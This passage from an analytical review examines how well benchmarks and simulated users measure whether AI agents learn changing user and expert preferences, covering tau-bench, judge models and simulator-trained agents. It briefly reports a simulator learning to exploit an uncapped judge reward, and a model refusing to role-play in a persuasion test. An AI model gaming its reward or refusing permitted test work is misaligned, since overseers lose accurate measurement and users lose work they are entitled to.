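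UserBench measures the share of preferences an agent uncovers separately from the quality of its choice, which distinguishes an agent that fails to ask from one that asks and chooses badly. Claude drew out the most preferences, 34 per cent against GPT-4o's 27, but scored slightly lower. When the agents could suggest several options and keep the best result, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 while the share of preferences it learned fell to 15 per cent. It was covering more possibilities without understanding the traveller any better. An underwriter would probably not consider it an improvement to receive five memos and have to find the good one herself.

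But the share of preferences revealed doesn't show whether the agent understood the hints. An agent that hears about a packed schedule and books a flight with two stops may have missed the hint or understood and ignored it.

### Learning across repeated encounters

An underwriter would also expect an agent to remember her preferences when it writes the next memo. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn about a customer over ten shopping sessions. In the main experiment, the same customer wanted a different type of product each time, such as hair gel and then a rice dish. GPT-4o played the customer, answering questions and commenting on each recommendation.

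The customer's tastes don't change, and the agent learns more about them from session to session, so this is gradual disclosure again. Language models wrote the customer descriptions, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated how much each customer would like each product on a scale from 0 to 100. No specialist wrote or checked the tastes. The agent's regret is the best product's score minus the score of the product it recommended.

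Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o, two Gemini 2.5 models and two Claude 4 models through 40 repetitions of the ten sessions. None improved from session to session, although they generally asked fewer questions in later ones. Asking fewer questions would have been sensible if the models had learned what the customer liked. Regret measures only the final recommendation, so it can't show whether a model forgot an earlier comment or remembered but failed to apply it.

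To show that improvement was possible, the researchers assembled a series of ten sessions in which regret fell from 45 to 0. They searched by hand for a session with lower regret at each step, so the decline partly reflects their selection. The series shows that good recommendations existed, but it doesn't measure how much a capable agent would have learned about rice from sessions on hair gel.

Asawa and colleagues have a better way to isolate learning. They run the same system on the same problems with and without memory of earlier ones, and calculate

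gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input, had an average gain of 25.4 per cent over the six tasks. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with the same setup, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 per cent.

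Special memory tools mostly didn't help. Sonnet gained only 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead of the full history. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much as giving the same model the full history.

The researchers also divide the gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its old experience to use. *Plasticity* is the gain on the following problems, when it can learn from feedback on the new situation. GPT-5.4 with the full history showed almost no stability, while Sonnet with notes was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. This resembles the tension between remembering and forgetting that Besbes and colleagues described in theory. Neither part separately measures whether the agent noticed the change, since an agent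 that adapts slowly may have missed the change or may not know how to respond to it.

The six tasks also show why a developer should know which kind of change an agent faces. The poker task involves external change. The opponent changes its style of play at set points and later returns to earlier styles, so an agent that has discarded what it learned about them has to learn it again. A radio-monitoring task involves gradual disclosure. More transmitters become visible over time, but the correct answer includes all of them from the start, so the agent should keep everything it has already found.

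Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ranks first among 12 systems on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, the same number of systems as in the paper. Snorkel's overview of its leaderboards lists scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a different test, so Sonnet's lead probably means that nobody has entered the newer models on this benchmark.

### Tests with professional tasks

That other test, *Agents' Last Exam*, covers long professional workflows. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 38.2 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 34.2 per cent. The overview doesn't mention requirements that change during the work, so these scores can't be taken as evidence of how well the newest models adapt.

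*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) draws on more than 50 industry experts, many more than the tests above. They created 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles. An evaluation agent grades the work against 16,125 criteria written by people. The assignments in a series differ, but knowledge from one is useful in another. This tests whether an agent can reuse experience, which is different from following an expert whose standard changes.

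*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several other tests of learning across tasks, including FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as news arrives in date order. The world changes during that test, but forecasts are still judged by whether they turn out to be right.

None of the five main benchmarks in this section includes output-driven or agent-induced change. A developer could add output-driven change to a professional test by having an expert write a second set of criteria in advance and specifying which features of a submission would trigger it. The developer could then check whether the agent's next submission met the new criteria and the old ones that still applied.

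## Comparisons of simulated users and experts with real ones

In three of the five main benchmarks above, a language model played the customer or traveller, so the agents' scores depended partly on how that model behaved. To measure this effect, researchers have had people and language models play the same customers. They have also compared models' ratings with people's, and in a few cases with specialists'. Most of the people were paid volunteers with fixed goals.

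### People and simulators on the same tasks

τ-bench (tau-bench), the predecessor of τ²-bench, is a test of customer-service agents with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The user gets written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants. It can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

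A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced it with 451 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how well the conversation had gone. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any differences should come from the users. No specialists took part, and the customers' instructions never changed.

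### The six parts of the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts describe how users talk:

- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much detail users give and how early
- clarification, which includes questions, expressions of doubt and objections
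- error reaction, which includes frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each part averages several features. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the score for that feature is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

For the fifth part, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the difference, at each level, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people. The weighted average of these differences is the expected calibration error, and the score is 100 × (1 − error). The sixth part measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversations. The index is the plain average of all six parts.

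DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0. The table shows its scores beside those from comparing the groups of people with each other.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
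| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 because two groups of people also differ a little. DeepSeek's single score of 76.0 doesn't show that it comes close to people on outcomes and error reaction but is far behind on style and ratings.

The index also compares averages, which can hide differences between people, as they did with examiners. If every simulated customer were polite in 15.3 per cent of messages, the simulator would get a perfect score for politeness, even if half the real customers were never polite and the other half often were.

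More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small, older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. The index tended to rise with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on a version of the index without the ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3, compared with 91.8 when people were compared with each other.

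### Politeness, disclosure and reactions to errors

The simulated customers mostly wrote more and volunteered more information than real people did. About 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed only those, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

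People and simulators also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant curtly told it twice that this was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help, and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip GPT-4o was trying to change. Across all tasks, 19.1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages suggested a different approach, compared with 8.4 per cent of people's.

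These two examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is after errors. The researchers counted words of frustration and changes of approach in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. "Instead" counted as a change of approach even if the customer was only choosing a different colour.

An underwriter who behaved like GPT-4o would teach an agent poorly. She would list everything she wanted in her first message, so the agent wouldn't need to ask. If the agent misread the claims history, she might politely suggest another approach without saying that the figures were wrong.

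Zhou and colleagues tested on 50 tasks whether telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person would fix this. Their new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | More realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Words in the first two messages (% of all the user's words) | 32 | 43 | 38 |
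| Messages expressing uncertainty (%) | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Messages showing emotion (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages changing approach (%) | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it became twice as uncertain as a person, and it showed less emotion although the prompt had asked for more. The error in predicting the agent's success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work. The result suggests that a developer who writes "be an impatient underwriter" should measure how the instruction changes the model's behavior.

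### Success rates with people and with simulators

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' openness and patience. That explanation fits the conversations, but the researchers didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which raised the success rate.

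By contrast, the agent did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people or simulate users than it did with real people. These small models also scored low on the index, so Zhou and colleagues think they failed to follow their instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator can therefore bring an agent's score closer to its score with people just by simulating the user poorly.

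Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap in *MIMESIS*. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench tasks with real users and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when each of three leading models simulated the users. The difference is 19 to 21 points, compared with at most about 14 in the earlier study.

However, the human figure seems to come from Zhou and colleagues' earlier study, in which the agent was GPT-5.2. Phan and colleagues don't describe any new τ-bench conversations with people, and their human figure matches the earlier one to one decimal place. Their human reference scores for style, information, clarification, error reaction and outcomes also match after rounding. If they reused the figure, both the user and the agent differ in the comparison, and some of the 19 to 21 points may reflect a better agent.

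This would also affect the claim in *MIMESIS* that its simulator reproduces human outcomes unusually well. If GPT-5.5 would succeed with real people 75 per cent of the time, a perfectly faithful simulator would produce the same rate but appear 11 points too easy, while a simulator that was 11 points too hard would appear perfect. *MIMESIS* reports a calibration error of 0.069 for its simulator, lower than the 0.081 between groups of people. That result is hard to interpret until someone tests the same agent with both real and simulated users.

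### Differences between groups of users

A simulator that matches the average person may still match some people badly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a GPT-4o agent on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The participants were ordinary users with fixed instructions, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

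The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

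The simulator was also less accurate for the second dialect group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points against 11.7. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and between 15.6 and 18.9 for the four other groups. Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries, so a simulator can represent one population less accurately than another even when the agent succeeds about equally often with both.

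However, part of the calibration error probably comes from the study's design. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then used those same five runs as the simulator's success rate. If the true rate on a task is 20 per cent, the agent has a 33 per cent chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0 per cent group. In a second set of runs with the same simulated user, the agent would succeed on some of the tasks in that group. Its 30.8 per cent success rate with real people on the hardest tasks therefore overstates how wrong the simulator was. The design doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew from the same 18 tasks.

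The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between testing two versions of an agent could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9 per cent of the simulated conversations but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. They blamed the user in 62.2 per cent of the human ones, for example for misreading the instructions or carrying out only part of them. An agent that practises with simulated users gets less experience of clearing up such misunderstandings.

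Nobody in this study was an expert, and specialists may vary less in how they write to a colleague. But they differ in other ways, so a simulated underwriter based on the habits of one large American insurer could misrepresent underwriters at a small firm in Nairobi for the same reason that the simulated shoppers misrepresented some real shoppers.

### Attempts at more convincing simulators

Since a prompt alone doesn't reliably produce humanlike behaviour, some researchers train the simulator instead. The obvious method, rewarding it for writing what the real person wrote, penalises most of the other replies that person could reasonably have given.

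*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator for being hard to distinguish from the person it imitates. A judge model sees the person's earlier messages and two unlabelled replies, one from the person and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6, so scores above 5 earn nothing extra. In early trials without that cap, the simulator learned to produce replies that the judge considered more human than real ones.

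They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. People who can't tell the difference should pick the simulator's reply about half the time. They picked it 57 per cent of the time for messages to a chatbot and 50 per cent for Reddit comments. A version trained only to imitate replies was picked 49 and 41 per cent of the time. The chatbot result is good, but the imitation-only version already fooled people about half the time on those messages, so this test leaves little room to show improvement. It also covers only one reply at a time, while the problems in τ-bench appeared over whole conversations.

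Whole conversations seem harder to simulate convincingly. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations, people's own notes about why they wrote what they wrote, and 13 patterns of difficult behaviour. On one test, it matched human conversations on 94.0 per cent of judgements about features such as style and pacing, compared with 80.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On another, a judge model had to tell simulated conversations from human ones. The simulator came closer to fooling the judge than any other model, but its score was 38.7 points away from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the judge was right more often than not, it was right about 89 per cent of the time. So a simulator can match people on nearly every feature a developer lists and still be easy to recognise.

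A third approach keeps an ordinary language model and searches for better descriptions, called personas, of the people it should play. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) start with a program that writes personas. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the researchers keep the versions that score best on two measures. The first is how often a classifier mistakes the resulting conversations for human ones, based on 19 features such as the length and politeness of messages. The second is how well a set of personas covers the variety among real users. The researchers match each real conversation to the most similar simulated one, and vice versa, and penalise large distances between the matches. Without this second measure, the program could produce personas that are convincing but nearly identical.

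Human judges who didn't know the source took users with the evolved personas for human 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as they did the standard simulators. This result is much more encouraging than the one from Zhou and colleagues' single hand-written prompt, perhaps because the search measures the effect of each edit and discards those that make the simulation worse. But the personas change only how the customer talks. The customer's goals are fixed by design, and the classifier doesn't measure whether the customer would accept the right result.

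### Rating an agent's work

A simulated underwriter has to talk like an underwriter and recognise a good memo, and a model that does one well may do the other badly. In Zhou and colleagues' study of 31 simulators, Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest for communication style (22.1) but highest for ratings (78.3). GPT-5.1 was the closest to people in error reaction but scored below most models for ratings. A developer who chose a simulated underwriter for how well it converses could easily end up with a poor judge of memos, which is a reason to use separate programs for conversation and judging.

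GPT-5.1 generally rated the agent higher than people did. Its ratings of whether the agent seemed human were higher by 55 per cent of the scale on average, and its overall scores were higher by 18 per cent of the scale. But it gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the agent had completed the task. The same correction therefore wouldn't work for all its ratings, because lowering them would make the task-completion ratings less accurate.

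τ-bench's automatic reward didn't agree well with people either. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that got a reward of 0. And in 33 per cent of those that got a reward of 1, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the second kind may be cases where the agent correctly refused a request that broke the rules, which the reward counts as a success.

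The participants may have been wrong, though. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy because the agent promised a refund that it never recorded. The reward can be wrong too, since earlier audits found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and checks. The difference between satisfaction and correctness matters even more in expert work, as with the underwriter who approves a memo that hides a flood.

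### How judge models compare with specialists

The participants in those studies could say whether they were satisfied but not whether a diagnosis or a contract was sound. Three studies from 2025 compared judge models with specialists in the relevant fields. In all three, the specialists' standards stayed fixed.

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each one, such as advising emergency care. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI tested the judge by comparing its decisions with physicians' decisions on a shared set of criteria. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on macro F1, which averages how well a judge recognises met criteria and how well it recognises unmet ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Physicians also disagreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 did better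 than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

This is good evidence that a model can apply physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians do, but not that it would have thought of those criteria. In the warehouse environment, a judge model that receives the current weights also has the easier task of applying criteria rather than coming up with them.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Experienced professionals compared pieces of work, such as legal briefs or spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. An automated grader built to predict their verdicts agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time.

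Szymanski and colleagues had specialists in dietetics and mental health choose the better of two answers, and compared their choices with those of a judge model. The model's choice matched the specialists' in 68 per cent of cases in dietetics and 64 per cent in mental health, where guessing would give about 50 per cent in either field. The specialists agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the model.

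GDPval's five-point gap may understate how far the grader is behind a professional, because a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. As a simplification, suppose every verdict is a choice between two options, and each professional independently has an 82 per cent chance of picking the option most colleagues would pick. Two professionals then agree about 71 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), while a judge that always picked the majority's option would agree with an individual professional 82 per cent of the time. The grader, which agrees 66 per cent of the time, would pick the majority's option in only about 75 per cent of cases. The gap could therefore be closer to seven points, and both the grader and the professionals would be well short of always picking the majority's option.

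### Errors that an average can hide

An agreement rate treats all disagreements alike. Suppose an insurer has 100 memos, five of which leave out a serious flood. A judge model that passes every memo agrees with a careful underwriter 95 per cent of the time but misses all five floods. A second judge catches all five but also rejects ten sound memos, so its agreement rate is only 90 per cent. The insurer would be better off with the second judge, since ten unnecessary reviews probably cost less than one missed flood.

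Zhou and colleagues' quality check is a small real example, though it didn't involve specialists. They used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants hadn't played their part properly. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had also checked, the model agreed with the researcher on 43 (84 per cent). But the researcher had accepted 40 of the 51, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.6. The model accepted two of the 11 conversations that the researcher had rejected, and rejected six of the 40 that the researcher had accepted.

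Those six are a concern for the study. The model was instructed to check for natural role-play and authentic answers, so it may have discarded some real people for behaving differently from what a language model would predict. The behavior in the human reference data could then be slightly tidier than that of the customers it represents.

A developer should therefore report a judge model's errors separately for sound and unsound work, and include many of the rare cases that specialists consider serious. Five flood memos are too few to distinguish a judge that catches 60 per cent of such cases from one that catches 90 per cent. Training can also make these cases more common, as it did with flattery in the earlier example, so an agreement rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

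### Checking a simulated change of standard

None of these studies compared a simulated change of standard with a real one. Phan and colleagues come closest, because one of their 13 patterns is "incremental goalpost shifting", in which a user adds or tightens requirements after the agent has made progress. They derived the patterns from ThoughtTrace, Jin and colleagues' collection of conversations and private notes. GPT-5.6 identified 94 instances of goalpost shifting in that collection, 13.4 per cent of the behaviours it counted. The most common pattern, at 40.7 per cent, was judging an answer by a criterion that the user hadn't stated.

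So real people did behave in these ways, although they were ordinary users and a language model did the labelling. The difficulty is what happened next. To teach the patterns, Phan and colleagues had the simulator play customers in invented support cases, and GPT-5.5 scored the result:

reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e is how clearly the customer showed the pattern, p is whether it came at a suitable moment, n is how natural it seemed and c is whether it fitted the case. Across all the patterns, the average reward rose from 0.647 to 0.875. But GPT-5.5 decided which moments were suitable. Nobody compared the timing, size or cause of simulated shifts with those of real people's shifts in the same situations. The pattern also combines gradual disclosure with output-driven change, so the simulator could learn to add demands without learning why people add them.

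A researcher could test the simulation directly by showing the same six memos, in the same order, to several real underwriters and to the simulation, with the surprising flood figure in the third memo. The memos need to be fixed because, if real and simulated underwriters each worked with a live agent, their first comments would differ, the agent would write different second drafts, and the later scores would not be comparable. After each memo, each underwriter would score accuracy, brevity and sourcing separately and give an overall verdict. The researcher could then estimate how much weight each underwriter gave to sourcing before and after the flood figure. Another group would see a series without that figure, to show how much the weights change without it. The warehouse program raises the weight on sourcing from 0.1 to 0.5 in one step. If real underwriters raised it to 0.2 over three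 memos, the developer would know to change both the size of the increase and the number of memos it takes.

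## Training experiments and whether their gains reach real people

Training an agent with a simulated underwriter might not improve the memos it writes for real underwriters, even if the simulated one changes her standard exactly as they do. To find out, a developer has to test the trained agent. The easiest test to run uses the same simulator as the training. A stricter one uses simulators that weren't used in training, and the strictest uses people. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 used at least one of the stricter tests, but none involved specialists, and the users' goals almost always stayed fixed.

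### Rewards for turns and for whole episodes

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, turned eight tasks into training environments, which they call gyms. Their agents trained in five of them:

- booking travel for the traveller from UserBench
- serving τ-bench's customers
- solving a riddle by asking about a strange story
- working out a hidden rule that turns one number into another
- persuading a user to change an opinion.

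In the three environments held out for testing, the agent clarifies a vague request, guesses what the user is thinking of, or answers questions with a search engine. A language model plays the user, and fixed rules track the agent's progress.

Persuasion is the only one of these tasks in which the user's judgement is supposed to change, and the agent earns its reward by changing it.

The gyms can give a reward after every turn, but GRPO, the training method described earlier, needs one score per episode to compare the episodes in a group. Qian and colleagues tried summing the turn rewards with and without a discount on later ones. If one agent earns a reward of 1 on its first turn and another earns it on its third, the plain sum gives both a score of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the slower agent's score falls to 0.64.

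They also had to decide how to share credit among the turns. Using each turn's own reward made training collapse, because most turns earn nothing, even useful ones such as a question that narrows the possible answers. Giving every turn equal credit worked best. With equal credit, their larger agent, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.565 with discounting and 0.508 with the plain sum. Other ways of sharing the credit changed its average by at most 0.03.

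As a side effect, discounting could reward an agent for getting approval before the expert's standards change. If the underwriter is going to ask for sources at turn 4, an agent can earn more by getting its memo approved at turn 3. That saves her time if she is only becoming fussier, but it leaves the insurer with an outdated memo if a new regulation is coming.

Qwen3-32B played the users during RL, and GPT-4o played them in the tests. The trained 8-billion-parameter agent still scored higher than GPT-4o (0.445) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470) did as agents, so the gains persisted with a different simulator. However, GPT-4o wasn't completely new to the trained agents, because before RL they had learned from sample conversations in which it played both the agent and the user.

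In another comparison, agents trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally did better than those trained with Qwen3-32B. Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger simulators help, though they acknowledge that using GPT-4o in both training and testing probably contributed. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to test both groups of agents with a third simulator.

They also replaced the simulated user with people in two of the games. In the guessing game, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78, or from 25 correct guesses out of 41 to 32. Its score on the riddles rose from 0.18 to 0.30. GPT-4o, the simulated user, had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the games as a joint effort and gave hints.

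This test shows that the trained agents can work with people, but not that training made them better at it, because no untrained agent played with people. An untrained agent might have benefited just as much from the hints. The result is also the opposite of τ-bench's, where the agent did worse with people than with most general-purpose simulators, so whether people are harder partners than simulators depends on the task.

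### Training with deliberately difficult users

*MIMESIS* uses the same gyms to test whether a more realistic simulator produces better agents. Phan and colleagues trained a language model as the simulator in three stages. It first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of text. It then learned from the notes in ThoughtTrace to write a private thought before each message. Finally, it trained by RL on 24 tasks, one of which taught it the 13 patterns of difficult behaviour.

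These patterns of difficult behaviour include unstated criteria, changing standards, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and contradicting an earlier requirement without acknowledging it. A third of the practice cases called for no difficult behaviour, to keep the simulator from becoming difficult all the time.

Phan and colleagues then stopped training the simulator and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter agent in UserRL's five training gyms. They trained another copy of the agent in the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user. Nine other simulators, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several small models built to imitate people, played the users in the tests.

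The agent that trained with *MIMESIS* did better with all nine test users. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent that trained with GPT-5.5 and about 18.5 for the untrained agent. Its lead was 4.3 points with GPT-5.6 as the test user, even though one might expect training with GPT-5.5 to help there.

The gains differ widely between the gyms, though. The average counts each of the 1,010 test tasks once, and 471 of them are travel bookings, where changing the training simulator from GPT-5.5 to *MIMESIS* raised the score only from 13.3 to 13.8. About two-thirds of the overall improvement comes from the gyms for number rules and vague requests, which contain 12 per cent of the tasks. In the number gym, the score rose from 6.3 to 20.5. A more humanlike user would not obviously help an agent find an arithmetic rule, so part of the advantage may have another cause. The scores also come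 without margins of error.

One of the nine test users, Claude Opus 5, added no information about persuasion because it refused to play the person being persuaded, and the program gave every agent zero. A developer who saw only the average might have blamed the agents.

The simulator's private thoughts have a further use in training. After a conversation, another language model reads what the simulated user thought and said next, and writes a short coaching note on each of the agent's replies. A copy of the agent then rates the original reply as if it had known the note in advance. Training reinforces a word more strongly if the note makes it more likely. The weight is

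g = σ(β · [log p(word with note) − log p(word without note)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 5. If the note raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is about 0.97, and if it lowers the probability to 0.1, the weight is about 0.03. The finished agent never sees any notes.

A simulated underwriter might think, "I can't defend this price to my manager", but only say that the memo needs work. A coach could turn that thought into advice to explain the price first. Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1 and the travel score from 13.8 to 17.4. Coaching should suit experts who don't state their criteria, provided that the simulated thoughts resemble real ones. If real underwriters reject such memos for another reason, the agent will learn to fix the wrong thing.

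These results don't show that shifting goalposts made the agents better. Phan and colleagues removed the training on all 13 difficult behaviours at once, and compared only how closely the simulators with and without that training resembled people. They didn't train an agent with the reduced simulator. They also didn't test the trained agents with people, and they acknowledge that transfer to human users is untested.

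### Rewards that look ahead, and a study with people

*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), tested a trained assistant with people. The assistant's reward estimates how a reply affects later turns. A simulated user continues the conversation several times from each possible reply, and the reward is the average score of those continuations. The score combines task success, how well the assistant involves the user, and a penalty for length.

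Suppose the warehouse agent can either write a draft immediately or ask which figures need sources. The draft looks more useful at first, but two simulated continuations from it end with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, while two from the question end with 0.8 and 0.9. Averaging these scores gives the draft a reward of 0.65 and the question 0.85, although the question adds nothing to the memo by itself.

In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut time spent by 10.4 per cent. The assistant had trained with a language model playing the user, so training with such a simulator can lead to gains for real people. But the experiment didn't compare different simulators, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the simulated user rather than the reward. The participants were ordinary writers, and the researchers didn't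 change anyone's standards.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users but kept the training method and judge models the same, so differences between the finished assistants should come from the simulators.

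Most of the simulators were based on the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Three were role-playing simulators that differed in their instructions:

- The basic version wrote the whole of the user's side from a short description of the user's goal.
- Another version started with a real person's opening message and wrote the rest.
- The most elaborate version also had personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

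A fourth simulator was fine-tuned on what people wrote in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It also started each training conversation with a real opening message.

The assistant, a small model with 3 billion parameters, was given the conversation but not the description of the user's goal. After up to five exchanges, two judge models that were given the goal scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. Each training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

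Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
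|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-playing simulator v. untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator v. untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator v. trained with basic role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50 per cent means that people had no preference overall. They showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator over the untrained one, although the interval is consistent with a small improvement. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a real but moderate improvement, with people still preferring the untrained assistant in roughly four out of ten comparisons.

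Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to the conversation, but some found its responses too long when they wanted a short text. The other trained assistant wrote complete, polished drafts that many found stiff and full of bullet points. That style would probably annoy an underwriter with ten memos to read, but nobody has asked underwriters about it.

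One weakness of the comparison is that the basic role-playing simulator invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned one used real ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from the openings and not from how the simulators reacted to the assistant. The people in the study didn't judge the assistants trained with the two better role-playing simulators, though their judgments would have helped to separate these effects.

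### Results on WildBench

All four trained assistants were tested on WildBench, an automatic test with 1,024 real conversations that WildChat's developers had held back. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and a panel of judge models not used in training checks that reply against about 11 questions written for the conversation.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met (%) | Win rate against untrained assistant (%) | Win rate of assistant trained with fine-tuned simulator against this one (%) |
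|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – | 68.4 |
| Basic role-playing | 53.6 | 55.4 | 63.9 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Role-playing, personas | 57.7 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5 | 68.4 | – |

Real opening messages helped, but the fine-tuned simulator still produced the better assistant when both simulators used them, so its advantage can't come from the openings alone. WildBench somewhat favours that simulator because the benchmark's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The study with people is a useful check on this bias because the participants chose their own topics.

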